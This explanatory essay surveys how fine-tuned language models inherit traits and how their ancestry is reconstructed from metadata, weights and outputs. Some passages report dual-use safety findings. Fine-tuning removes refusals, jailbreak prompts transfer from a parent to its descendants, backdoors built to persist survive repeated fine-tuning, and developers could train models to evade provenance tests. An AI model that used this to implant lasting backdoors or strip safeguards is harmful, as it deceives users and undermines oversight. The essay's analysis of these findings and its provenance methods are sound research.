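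Gan and Isola combined the 50 best variants of one model by majority vote. They attributed 19.0 percentage points of the gain on school mathematics problems to answers in the required format and 12.3 to problems that the original model had got wrong. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) obtained similar gains without changing the weights, by adding a fixed random bias for or against each output word. This shows that higher scores are weak evidence of useful variation near the original weights, though it doesn't rule such variation out.

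### Why a small change in weights can matter so much

Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and changes them in many small steps. The learning rate sets the size of each step, and *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) used a rate of 0.00001. One pass through 20,000 examples in batches of 16 takes 1,250 steps. With the usual training algorithms, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, so over that pass a weight can't move much more than 0.0125 from its starting value. Most weights move much less because successive steps partly cancel.

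A fine-tuned model's weights stay close to its parent's. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, built 25 small family trees of models by repeated fine-tuning. They then linked the models in each tree so that the total distance between linked models' weights was as small as possible. This recovered every parent-child link, but didn't show which of the two models was the parent.

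Small weight changes can still alter behaviour a great deal, because training coordinates them. For example, a unit might add up 4,096 inputs, each of size 1. If every weight shifts up or down by 0.001 at random, the shifts mostly cancel and the total changes by about 0.001 × √4,096 ≈ 0.06. If every weight instead shifts in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by about 4.1. The coordinated change has 64 times the effect, even though the weights moved equally far.

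Chen and colleagues found the same contrast in real models. Moving the weights in a random direction was mostly safe, but they could always find a direction in which a very short move destroyed every skill they tested. Fine-tuning usually fell between these extremes. The change from Qwen2.5-7B to its official long-context version was about as harmless as a random one. Training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, moved the model in a riskier direction. Training on harmful examples quickly removed its refusals but left its other skills intact.

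LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, leaves the parent's weights as they are and stores the change to a large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. A 4,096 by 4,096 table has about 16.8 million entries, while two thin tables of 4,096 by 8 have 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. Removing the adapter restores the parent exactly. While attached, however, the adapter can change behaviour considerably, so the combined model may not keep the parent's traits even though the parent's weights are intact.

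### What survives one fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data sometimes weakens its refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which one pass through the Alpaca dataset raised the share of harmful responses from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8%. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on ordinary data and found that nearly all plain harmful requests still failed to produce harmful responses. One of their datasets was also Alpaca, so the data alone don't explain the different results, which probably come from differences in the models, training settings and test questions. Inherited safeguards can evidently survive fine-tuning, but the new model has to be tested to confirm that they did.

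Fine-tuned models can also inherit their parent's weaknesses. Tan and colleagues found that adversarial prompts developed against a parent worked on its fine-tuned descendants in about 9–40% of cases, compared with 30–70% for prompts developed against the descendants themselves. Prompts developed against unrelated models generally worked less well than the parent's, which is evidence that the weaknesses were inherited rather than common to all models.

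Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, looked at refusal inside the model. They subtracted a model's average internal activity on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones, which gives a direction associated with refusal. They then measured how closely this direction in popular derivatives matched the parent's, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated:

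| Derivative | Similarity to parent |
|---|---|
| Quantised copy | 0.97–0.99 |
| Adapter | 0.80–0.96 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.68–0.93 |
| Model altered to remove its refusals | about 0.5 |
| Independently trained model | near 0 |

The order fits the other evidence on fidelity. But a model still scored about 0.5 after someone deliberately removed its refusals. A model can keep the internal trace of a trait after losing the trait itself, so this similarity is much better evidence of ancestry than of safe behaviour.

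None of these comparisons shows how much of a descendant's behaviour comes from its parent and how much from its new training data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the two with a design similar to cross-fostering, in which biologists swap young animals between families. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on its own usual instruction data and, separately, on the other's. They ran each combination three times with different random settings and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in a question.

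Models that shared a parent resembled each other more than models that shared a dataset. Itzhak and colleagues scored how well each way of grouping the models fit, with 1 as the maximum. Grouping by parent scored 0.104, grouping by dataset scored 0.028, and random grouping scored 0.014. They found the same pattern in models that other developers had made from Llama 2 and Mistral. Inheritance therefore seems to outweigh the new data for these traits, though even the score for parent is low.

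Chance can also make models with the same parent and the same training data differ. When Itzhak and colleagues repeated the original fine-tuning as closely as they could and averaged three runs, the correlation between the new models' biases and those of the original fine-tuned model was only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The match was weaker partly because they used adapters and, for T5, a smaller dataset. But individual biases also differed considerably between runs that varied only in their random settings.

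### What survives several?

A lineage needs traits to last for more than one generation, but few experiments have tested whether they do. Among the clearest are those by Ogawa and colleagues, who built trees of fine-tuned models. In a typical tree, they fine-tuned a base model on mathematics problems or summarisation, then fine-tuned the result on translation or on turning data into text. One design added a third round. They checked whether the later models still assigned higher probability than the base model to correct answers from an ancestor's task.

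The descendants did so in 22 of 24 cases with the exact examples the ancestor had trained on, but in only 46% of cases with new examples of the same task, which is about chance level. The figure was 78% for new examples of the task each model was most recently fine-tuned on. The descendants had apparently retained particular training examples but lost most of the broader improvement.

This looks like catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills during later training. The evidence is limited, though, because 22 of the 24 cases involve only the immediate parent's task, and a lower probability for a reference answer may reflect a change in style rather than a lost skill. Chen and colleagues suggest that skills with narrow basins, such as coding in Llama and Qwen models, are the most likely to disappear. They also found that training a model to withstand random noise reduced forgetting,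 so developers may be able to make some traits more heritable on purpose.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tracked backdoors, hidden behaviours that someone has implanted in a model, through several successive fine-tunings of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. Ordinary backdoors weakened as the updates accumulated, but ones designed to last persisted at a rate of over 99%, with no loss of accuracy on normal tasks. Repeated fine-tuning can therefore weaken some traits while leaving others almost unchanged.

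## What do the recorded family trees of public models show?

The fine-tuning experiments described so far followed lineages for only a few generations. Laufer and colleagues collected the records of 1.86 million public models on Hugging Face and found some family trees nearly 40 generations deep. (The site has since passed three million models; Gilestro, 2026, *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*.) These records cover far more models than any experiment, but they consist of labels and descriptions written by uploaders or generated by software.

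### How the study compared relatives

The tag that names a fine-tuned model's parent has the form "base_model:finetune:[parent's name]". Anyone can trace a family tree by following these tags from child to parent. For example, a model in IBM's Granite 3.1 series heads a tree of 147 models that spans five generations. Its 18 children are 5 fine-tunes and 13 quantised copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have children, so the other 128 descendants all come from those two.

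Laufer and colleagues excluded quantised copies and adapters from their similarity analysis because these rarely have descendants. They also excluded merges, since a model with several parents doesn't fit in a tree. That left 191,072 links between a parent and its fine-tuned child.

They treated each model's metadata as its DNA. The metadata is a short structured text that lists details such as the model's task, licence, languages and software library. They counted how often each word or two-word phrase occurred in it, then multiplied the count by a weight for rarity, which is 2 for a term found in half of all records and 100 for a term found in 1% of them. The resulting numbers form a vector for each model, and the similarity of two models is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 1 if the weighted terms occur in the same proportions and 0 if the models have no terms in common.

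They also tried unweighted counts and a measure based on character-by-character edits, and applied all three methods to model cards, the pages that describe models to users. The broad pattern was the same each time.

### Why are siblings more alike than parent and child?

Models in the same family resembled each other considerably more than random pairs did. Resemblance fell with the number of generations between two models. But siblings (models fine-tuned from the same parent) resembled each other more than they resembled the parent.

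Random copying errors would make models match their parents more often than their siblings. Suppose each label changes with probability m, and two changed labels almost never match. A child then matches its parent with probability 1 − m, but two siblings match only if neither changed, which has probability (1 − m)². If m is 0.15, these probabilities are 85% and 72%. In the recorded family trees, siblings instead match each other more often than they match their parents, so Laufer and colleagues inferred that changes are frequent and tend to go in the same direction across siblings.

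Even if every change produced the same new label, two siblings would match with probability (1 − m)² + m², where m is the probability that a child's label differs from its parent's. This exceeds 1 − m, the probability that a child matches its parent, only when m is above 0.5. Siblings would therefore match each other more often than they match their parent only if more than half of the children changed the label in the same way. Licences and tasks change much less often than that on average, so they could produce this result only if their changes were concentrated in certain families.

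The parent tag fully meets the requirement, because every direct fine-tune of the Granite model has a tag naming that model, while the Granite model has no such tag. Laufer and colleagues don't describe removing these tags before the comparison, so siblings may look more alike partly because their records name the same parent.

The model cards have a similar problem, because some of the resemblance between them comes from a shared environment, which doesn't count as heredity. About 30% of derivatives have cards with phrases like "automatically generated", which apparently come from the software people use to make fine-tunes and adapters. Siblings made with the same software share its standard text, which a parent with a handwritten card lacks.

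Large families also dominate the sample. A parent with 500 children supplies 124,750 sibling pairs, whereas a parent with two children supplies one. The 191,072 links give about 119.8 million sibling pairs, so the average fine-tuned model has roughly 1,250 siblings. The pattern isn't universal, either, because in groups where one of two siblings had a child of its own, Laufer and colleagues found a parent-child pair that was more alike than the siblings.

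### Which labels change, and in what direction?

Licences changed in 14.98% of 320,065 observed inheritances, or about 48,000 times. The inheritances outnumber the fine-tuning links, so they presumably include other kinds of derivative. Laufer and colleagues put the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the changes, and 84% of changes ran from a licence earlier in the order to a later one. If changes between any two licences were equally common in both directions, no order could fit much more than half of them.

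When licences changed, derivatives usually moved from licences that companies had written for their own models, such as Google's Gemma licence, to permissive licences, which allow almost any use, or copyleft licences, which require further derivatives to keep the same terms. The Gemma licence obliges people who distribute derivatives to pass on its terms, including limits on use, yet it changed most often to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such limits. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement.

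Other work has also found that restrictive licence terms tend to disappear. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) studied 317,133 language models and classed 34.8% of the licence patterns along lineages as incompatible. The most common conflict was a change from a non-commercial licence to a commercial one. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) traced licences from datasets to the models trained on them. Permissive terms survived in 82.8% of cases, but terms that require derivatives to carry the same licence survived in only 3.9%.

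Task labels changed in 23% of inheritances, and 95% of those changes followed a single order, roughly from extracting features of text or speech, through translation and text generation, to classification. Laufer and colleagues hypothesize that this order mirrors the stages of developing a machine-learning system.

The rate also differs greatly between tasks. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* reports that only 50 of 22,928 fine-tunes of text-generation models had a label for working with both images and text. Of the fine-tunes whose parents had such a label, 34% lost it.

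Base models with many descendants often list many languages, while their derivatives tend to list one or a few, usually including English. A parent's model card is also about twice as long as its child's on average, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters.

Laufer and colleagues attribute these trends to environmental pressures. But each trend is a change between parent and child, so it belongs to the second term of the Price equation, transmission bias, and would occur even if every model had the same number of derivatives. To show that selection favours permissive licences, researchers would need evidence that models with those licences gain more derivatives than others.

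A consistent trend does not prove that the variation is directed, meaning that someone made the changes because they expected them to help. A developer may choose a licence to attract users, but a program that fills in a standard model card produces an equally consistent trend without anyone judging that the changes would help.

### How far can labels be trusted?

A label can change while the model stays the same. Someone could download a model, replace its licence tag and upload the same weights again. A developer could also train away a model's refusals without changing any of its labels. Similarly, the trend towards English labels doesn't necessarily mean that models are losing other languages. If a developer fine-tunes a multilingual model on English text and lists only English, the model may still be able to write French.

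Many of the apparent changes from text to vision could be labelling errors. In *Founder effects*, 14 of 10,487 quantised copies of text-generation models (0.13%) had an image-and-text label. Rounding a model's weights can't give it the ability to process images, so in these cases the label of either the parent or the copy is presumably wrong. The rate for fine-tunes was 0.22%, and the margins of error overlap.

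Even a licence label is a poor guide to the licence. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 4,077 models with permissive labels and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text, which those licences require people to pass on. Among models trained on datasets that had a proper licence and copyright notice, only 27.59% kept the notice. Labels and legal text are evidently copied with very different fidelity.

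The parent tag is ambiguous too. According to *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), the fine-tuning tag covers ordinary fine-tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning from human feedback. A mutation rate for "fine-tunes" may therefore average over several inheritance channels. Many records are also missing. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that 7.1% of models declare their training datasets.

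Configuration files are closer to the model itself, because the standard software reads them to build the network before it loads the weights. Ajibode and colleagues compared the names of the settings in these files but not their values, so a setting could count as unchanged even if its value was different. A core of 68 settings survived in all models, while derivatives dropped 2,405 others and added 751. They often dropped defaults for generating text, such as "temperature", which controls randomness, and added settings for a particular task or for quantisation. The core probably survives because a model without it may not load.

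The 15% and 23% figures measure how often people or software relabel models, not how often weights or behaviour change, so neither is a suitable error rate for Eigen's formula.

### How unequal is the number of offspring?

The records are better evidence of which models have descendants, although missing links also affect counts of descendants. For *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected 2.56 million records in February 2026 and built a network of 685,139 related models. Most had few or no direct derivatives, and a small minority had a great many.

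Among models with at least five derivatives, the number of derivatives roughly followed a power law with an exponent of 1.92. Under this fit, models with exactly 100 derivatives are about 83 times as common as models with exactly 1,000 (10^1.92 ≈ 83). When the exponent is below 2, the average does not converge as the sample grows, because occasional enormous families keep pulling it up. An estimate of selection among public models could therefore depend heavily on a few parents.

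It also matters which derivatives count as offspring. *hf derivatives monthly*, a dataset on Hugging Face, separates them by type:

| Organisation | All derivatives | Adapters | Fine-tunes | Quantised copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 134,553 | 94,320 | 28,908 | 9,564 |
| Google | 74,703 | 38,865 | 32,433 | 3,187 |
| Black Forest Labs | 38,823 | 37,779 | 812 | 211 |
| Meta | 38,818 | 13,225 | 21,056 | 3,597 |

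Qwen, a model family from Alibaba, has by far the most derivatives, but Google has more fine-tunes. Meta and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, have almost the same number of derivatives, but 97% of Black Forest Labs' are adapters. Adapters rarely have descendants, so the number of fine-tunes is probably a better guide than total derivatives to how many grandchildren a model will have.

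Most recorded lineages are short. Wei and colleagues found 29,286 models with both a recorded parent and recorded derivatives, which is fewer than 5% of derivatives. Fine-tuning lineages are somewhat longer. By Laufer and colleagues' counts, about 21% of fine-tuned models have a recorded grandparent and 6% have a recorded great-grandparent.

Wei and colleagues also asked whether later developers switch to a new derivative or keep building on its parent. For each of the 29,286 models, they looked at the derivatives that appeared within 90 days of its release and calculated

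score = (X − Z) / (X + Y + Z)

where X is the number built on the new model but not its parent, Z the number built on the parent but not the new model, and Y the number built on both. A score of 1 means that everyone switched and −1 that nobody did. The average was −0.53, with the largest peak near −1. Fine-tunes tended to score higher than other derivatives, and adapters lowest.

This is a harsh test for the children of popular models. If a model gains 100 derivatives while its parent gains 1,000, it scores about −0.82, even though very few models gain 100. Still, the low scores and the short lineages both suggest that developers usually go back to a well-known base model instead of building on someone else's improvement. The base model acts like the stored original that Eigen's theory leaves out. Because developers keep starting again from it, errors in derivatives don't accumulate, and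 neither do most improvements.

### How long do families last?

Engagement with a model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, according to *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026). *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that some base models gain fine-tunes in a rapid burst, but others gain them steadily.

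A brand can last much longer than any of its models. A later Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, counts 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with about 180–210 new ones a day through the first seven months of 2026. But Qwen is a series of separately released base models, and Wei and colleagues note that the public records may contain no link between Qwen2 and Qwen3. Laufer and colleagues treat two sizes of Qwen1.5 as founders of separate families. The recorded trees start again with each new base model, regardless of what data, code or methods Alibaba carried over from earlier releases.

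## Can a model's ancestry be worked out when no record exists?

Most public models have no usable record of their parents. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, analysed more than 800,000 models on Hugging Face. About 60% lacked information about their ancestry, including about 36% that had no model card at all. Cards that did give this information often named only the family's original base model. After checking 500 cards by hand, Horwitz and colleagues estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the immediate parent. That would leave about one model in five with a documented parent.

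Researchers have therefore tried to infer descent from the models themselves. This involves three tasks: testing whether two models are related, arranging related models in a tree, and finding out which of two linked models is the parent. A method can do one of these well and fail at the others. Access also limits which methods can be used. Anyone can compare the weights of published models, but when a company runs a model on its own servers, outsiders see only its answers or, at best, the probabilities of the words in them. Comparing weights or outputs also provides evidence about what models inherit.

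### Building a family tree from weights

Horwitz and colleagues' method, MoTHer, relies on the fact that fine-tuning leaves a model's weights close to its parent's. For each pair of models, it averages the distance between their weights across all layers. In a tree of 21 models, this average distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between two models.

Distance alone can't show which model is the parent. For that, MoTHer uses kurtosis, which is higher when a set of numbers contains more extreme values:

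kurtosis = average of (w − μ)⁴ / (average of (w − μ)²)²

Here w is a weight and μ is the mean weight in the layer. If five weights are +1 and five are −1, the kurtosis is 1. Changing one +1 to +3 and one −1 to −3 raises it to about 2.5.

Horwitz and colleagues found that kurtosis rises while a model trains on broad, general data and falls while it trains on a narrow task. If one of two models is a fine-tune of the other, the parent should have the higher kurtosis. The pattern held, at least approximately, in every successful training run they examined. They conjecture that it arises because narrow data requires less variety in the weights.

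MoTHer then adds a penalty to the distance of any link that runs in the wrong direction and looks for the tree with the lowest total in which every model except the root has exactly one parent. Suppose the distance is 1 between models P and Q, 1 between Q and R, and 1.4 between P and R. Kurtosis falls from P to Q to R, and the penalty is 0.3. The chain P→Q→R totals 2. Making Q the parent of both others totals 2.3, because the link from Q to P runs the wrong way, and the reverse chain R→Q→P totals 2.6. MoTHer would therefore choose P as the grandparent.

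In tests on image-recognition models, MoTHer placed 94% of fully fine-tuned models under the right parent, where guessing would give about 5%. Accuracy was lower on bigger trees, at 85% for a three-level tree and 79% for a five-level tree of 121 models with the same base.

The user has to tell MoTHer which kind of training separates the models. Horwitz and colleagues reversed the kurtosis rule for five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, because each had received more general training. MoTHer then recovered three of the four links, but misidentified version 1.4 as a child of version 1.3 instead of its sibling. A model like Composer 2, which went through continued pretraining and then reinforcement learning, could be even harder to trace, since its kurtosis might have risen and then fallen.

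### Testing whether two models share an origin

*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2026) proposes a test called MDIR that estimates how unlikely a resemblance between two models' weights would be by chance. A distance between the weights doesn't show this by itself.

MDIR usually begins with a model's embedding table, which contains a row of n numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). Rotating all the rows together and adjusting the other weights to match wouldn't change the model's answers, so training is unlikely to produce such a rotation. A descendant's table should therefore keep roughly the same orientation as its ancestor's, while two models that started from different random weights should have unrelated orientations.

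The test finds the rotation that best maps one table onto the other. It then adds up the diagonal entries of the rotation's matrix, a total known as the trace. For two identical tables the trace is n, and for two unrelated tables it is close to 0. Someone might have shuffled the columns, so MDIR searches for the reordering that gives the highest trace, c, and corrects for the n! reorderings it could have chosen. The probability of such a good match between unrelated models is then roughly

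p ≤ n! × e^(−c²/2)

For a table with 896 columns, n! is about e^5,199, so c must exceed about 102 to count as evidence.

Zhang and Goldstein tried this on a small Qwen model with 896 columns. They discarded its embedding table, replaced its tokeniser (the scheme that divides text into tokens) and trained it further. After 1.6 billion tokens, c was 94.5 and the test detected no relationship. After 3.3 billion, c was 179.6 and p was about 10^−4,750. The new table had evidently taken on the orientation of the inherited layers. I wouldn't take the exact exponent literally, since it assumes that unrelated tables have perfectly random orientations, but the result would still be significant if the exponent were far off.

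MDIR can also show which parts a model inherited. SOLAR-10.7B is an enlarged version of Mistral-7B. MDIR correctly found that SOLAR's layers were the first 24 layers of Mistral-7B followed by the last 24, so some of the middle layers appear twice.

To check whether training data alone could produce a match, Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models, one for each combination of two random starting points and two datasets. Models matched when they shared a starting point, even if their data differed, but not when they shared only a dataset. This is good evidence that MDIR detects inherited weights rather than shared training data. However, MDIR also matches models that merely began from the same random starting point, even if neither descends from the other.

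MDIR classified every pair correctly on LeaFBench, a public set of models with known relationships. But it doesn't build family trees, so given three related models, it can't determine which two are closest or which came first.

### Building a family tree from answers

When the weights are private, researchers have to compare behaviour. PhyloLM, by Nicolas Yax, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Stefano Palminteri, borrows a measure from population genetics. It treats a prompt like a gene and the possible next tokens like variants of that gene. According to Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, it compares models that share a tokeniser by Nei's genetic distance:

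D = −ln( Σpq / √(Σp² × Σq²) )

Here p and q are the probabilities that the two models give to the same token, and the sums run over all tokens. If one model answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, and the other answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, D is about 0.06. D is 0 if the two models' probabilities are identical. For models with different tokenisers, PhyloLM compares only the first four characters of the output, so it may miss differences that appear later in an answer.

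Wu and colleagues' method, LLM DNA, compares the meaning of whole answers. They gave each model 600 prompts and used a separate model to turn every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then joined each model's lists end to end and compressed the result into a short list, the model's "DNA". The distance between two models is the distance between their short lists.

Both methods then use neighbour joining, a standard way of building evolutionary trees from distances. Suppose A and B derive from one base model and C and D from another, and that further training has changed B and D much more than A and C. The distances might be:

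| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 9 | 14 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| D | 9 | 14 | 7 | 0 |

The closest pair is A and C, which is the wrong answer. Neighbour joining corrects for how far each model is from all the others. It calculates

score = (n − 2) × distance − (total for the first model) − (total for the second)

where n is the number of models and a model's total is the sum of its distances. The totals are 20 for A and C and 30 for B and D. A and B therefore score 2 × 7 − 20 − 30 = −36, and so do C and D. A and C score 2 × 4 − 20 − 20 = −32, as do the remaining pairs. The lowest score wins, so the method joins A to B and C to D. It also gives the lengths of the branches: 1 for A and C, 6 for B and D, and 2 for the branch between the two pairs.

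This tree has no root, so it doesn't show where the family began. Wu and colleagues put the root at the middle of the longest path, which here runs from B to D. The path is 14 units long, and its middle correctly falls between the two pairs. But if D's branch were 12 units instead of 6, the middle would fall on that branch, and D would wrongly appear to have split off before the other three separated. The rule works best when models change at similar speeds.

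Wu and colleagues infer from their tree of 305 models that Qwen and Gemma have evolved faster than Llama. That inference is hard to reconcile with how they chose the root, and branch length is a poor measure of how much training a model has had. When they fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on just 10 mathematics problems, its DNA moved by 0.69, and with 10,000 problems it moved by only 0.80.

Their tree also matches the order in which kinds of model appeared, from older designs such as Flan-T5 to Llama and Qwen. But Flan-T5 and Llama have different architectures and no common ancestor. Neighbour joining connects any set of models, related or not, so the deeper branches reflect similar behaviour rather than descent by copying.

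The evidence is better for close relatives. Wu and colleagues took 83 pairs of models that Hugging Face records as related and 83 random pairs, and trained a classifier on 80% of them. On the remaining pairs, LLM DNA reached an AUC of up to 0.992 and PhyloLM 0.788. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one, so 0.5 is chance. Each test used only about 33 pairs, and random pairs are easy to reject because most come from different families. But a rule that labelled models from the same organisation as related found only a third of the related pairs, so LLM DNA does more than recognise the developer.

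LLM DNA can also narrow down a model's ancestry when the record is incomplete. The model cards of Vicuna-7B v1.1 and Orca 2 13B describe each as a fine-tune of Llama but don't give the version. In LLM DNA's map, Vicuna falls among the Llama base models and Orca 2 among the Llama chat models.

### Looking for inherited mistakes

Scholars work out which medieval manuscript a scribe copied from by looking for shared errors. Two scribes may both get a passage right because the original was right, but they are unlikely to make the same strange mistake independently. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) applies this idea to language models. The method is named after the scholars' word for a family tree of manuscripts.

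Stemma starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and picks 40 that the suspected parent gets wrong in a distinctive way. The parent must choose the same wrong option for most orderings of the answers and should strongly prefer it, and an unrelated model must not usually choose it. The investigator then puts the 40 questions to the suspected descendant, each with its options in four different orders, and counts how many of the 160 answers match the parent's mistakes. The method requires the parent's probabilities to choose the questions, but only answers from the suspected descendant.

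The official chat version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as its parent on 39 of 40 selected questions, while the separately developed Qwen3-1.7B did so on 10. On 40 randomly chosen questions, they matched the parent on 32 and 21. The selected questions are better for detecting descent, but the random ones are a fairer measure of copying fidelity because the selection favours answers that are likely to survive. By that measure, the chat version kept 80% of its parent's answers, compared with a match rate of just over 50% for Qwen3-1.7B.

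Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, 98 of which were related pairs. Its AUC was 0.967. With the threshold set to flag at most 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma found 87.8% of the related ones, while the best of four rival methods found 19.4%. Much of Stemma's success comes from using questions that the parent model got wrong. With 40 random questions, its AUC was only 0.751, and restricting the choice to questions the parent got wrong raised it to 0.844 without any other selection.

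However, this comparison puts the competing methods at a disadvantage, because the base models received plain text while most of the suspect models received prompts in a chat format, which changes the wording of answers. When every model received plain text, a competing method that compares the next token reached an AUC of 0.988, ahead of Stemma's 0.965. Stemma still found 89.8% of related pairs at the 1% false-positive rate, compared with 81.6% for the other method.

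A false-positive rate of 1% may be acceptable for checking one suspected model, but not for searching a whole repository. If an investigator tested a million models, of which 1,000 descended from the one in question, Stemma would find about 878 of the descendants and wrongly flag up to 9,990 other models. As few as 8% of the models it flagged might then be real descendants. A large search would need a much stricter threshold, or a second test such as MDIR on the models that Stemma flags.

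### Using probabilities to find the parent

Stemma can't tell a parent model from its child. Ogawa and colleagues designed TRACE-Edge to do this without access to the models' weights. It needs the probabilities that each model gives to a set of known answers.

Fine-tuning on a task raises the probability of that task's training answers, and a descendant inherits at least part of the rise. TRACE-Edge measures the average change in log-probability on each task between a candidate parent and a child. If the candidate is the true parent, only the task on which the child was last trained should show a large change. The score is

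score = largest rise − the larger of (second-largest rise, size of the largest fall)

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on mathematics and then fine-tunes the result on translation. Translation rises by 0.5 and mathematics falls by 0.02 between the mathematics model and the final model, so the score is 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48. Translation rises by 0.5 and mathematics rises by 0.4 between the base model and the final model, so the score is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. If the final model is treated as the parent of the mathematics model, translation falls by 0.5 and the score is negative. TRACE-Edge then chooses the tree with the highest total score.

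The TRACE-Edge method identified 74% of parents when Ogawa and colleagues tested it with examples from the training data. Most of their trees had seven models, so random guessing would give about 17%. A more useful comparison is treating every model as a child of the base model, which gives 32%. With new examples of the same tasks, TRACE-Edge's accuracy fell to 56%, and it was 23% for the trees that started from an 8-billion-weight Llama model. TRACE-Set, a related method from the same team, did better with training examples (84%) but worse with new ones (50%).

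The drop fits the earlier finding that descendants retain an ancestor's training examples better than the skill those examples were meant to teach. It also limits the method's use, because an outsider rarely has the training data. Even with that data, the investigator needs a list of every task used in the family. To use TRACE-Edge, the investigator must also know which model is the base, although Ogawa and colleagues guessed this correctly for 22 of 25 trees with training examples and 15 of 25 with new ones.

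### Which kinds of derivative are easiest to trace?

No study has tested all of these methods on the same derivatives. Zhang and colleagues included fine-tuned, merged, quantised and distilled models, but reported only the combined result. MoTHer's tests and the refusal directions that Xu and Sheng measured allow a rough comparison:

| Derivative | MoTHer, image models | Similarity of refusal direction |
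|---|---|---|
| Quantised | 88% of parents found (89% before quantisation) | 0.97–0.99 |
| Adapter | 96–100% | 0.80–0.96 |
| Fully fine-tuned | 94% | 0.68–0.93 |
| Merged | both parents found in all 15 cases | 0.67–0.79 |
| Distilled | not tested | 0.53–0.63 |
| Pruned | 85% with 90% of weights removed | 0.29–0.34 |

(In the quantised test, half of the models were 8-bit copies. The similarities for distilled and pruned models come from one model of each kind and compare it with other derivatives of Llama 3.1 8B, not with the parent.)

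The two columns differ most for pruning. Deleting the smallest weights leaves the large ones unchanged, so the parent can still be identified from the weights after much of the behaviour has changed. In trees that mixed adapters with full fine-tuning, MoTHer's accuracy was 90% within each family but 83% overall, presumably because the distance measure suited to adapters doesn't work for fully fine-tuned models.

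Xu and Sheng used refusal directions to assign 76 derivatives to one of six base families and got every one right. The 76 included merges but no pruned or distilled models, which were the hardest to recognise. The method requires access to a model's internal activity, so it doesn't work on models that provide only answers.

In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, a "distilled" model counted as related to the model that supplied its starting weights, even though its training data came from a different teacher model. A match therefore shows that the student kept something of its original weights, not that the test can identify the teacher. A comparison of weights would normally miss the teacher altogether, even if the student had inherited traits from it.

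### How reconstructions go wrong

Shared training data can make unrelated models look related. Zhang and Goldstein cite research that found language models of different origins often give nearly identical answers to open-ended prompts. Stemma reduces this problem by using an unrelated model for comparison, and its test set included three Qwen families with similar designs and training. But if two developers train on the same set of flawed questions and answers, their models could well share even unusual mistakes. The experiment with two datasets and two starting points showed that comparing weights avoids this problem.

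Missing ancestors cause a different error. Suppose a company fine-tunes a public model P to make Q, keeps Q private, and publishes two fine-tunes of it, R and S. If Q is 1 unit from P, and R and S are each 0.3 units from Q, then R and S are about 0.6 units from each other and 1.3 from P. A method like MoTHer, which looks for a minimum spanning tree among the models it has, will make one sibling the parent of the other. TRACE-Edge also assumes that no ancestor is missing. Neighbour joining handles this case better because it infers ancestors that are not in the sample. However, it places every known model at the tip of a branch, so a published parent appears as a sibling of its own children. Public families contain both published parents and private intermediate versions, so neither kind of tree fits them fully.

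A merged model has several parents, but these trees allow each model only one. MoTHer's perfect result for merges came from a separate experiment in which Horwitz and colleagues averaged three image models in pairs and fine-tuned the results. The method only had to pick the two true parents from three candidates. Although each parent had equal weight in the merge, the descendants of one merge had a similarity of 0.98 to one parent's family and 0.19 to the other's. With hundreds of candidates, the method might easily miss the second parent.

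Most of the tests also assume that nobody is trying to hide the link. Zhang and colleagues note that a developer who knew where Stemma's questions came from could train a model to answer them differently, and suggest using private questions. Weights are harder to disguise. Zhang and Goldstein added random noise as large as the weights to the embedding table of Llama-3.2-3B. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 54% to 26%, about what guessing would give, but the trace was still 3,048 out of a possible 3,072. Reordering the columns or multiplying them all by a constant doesn't defeat MDIR either. However, Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that MDIR might miss other combinations of changes that leave a model's answers intact.

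### Two disputed models

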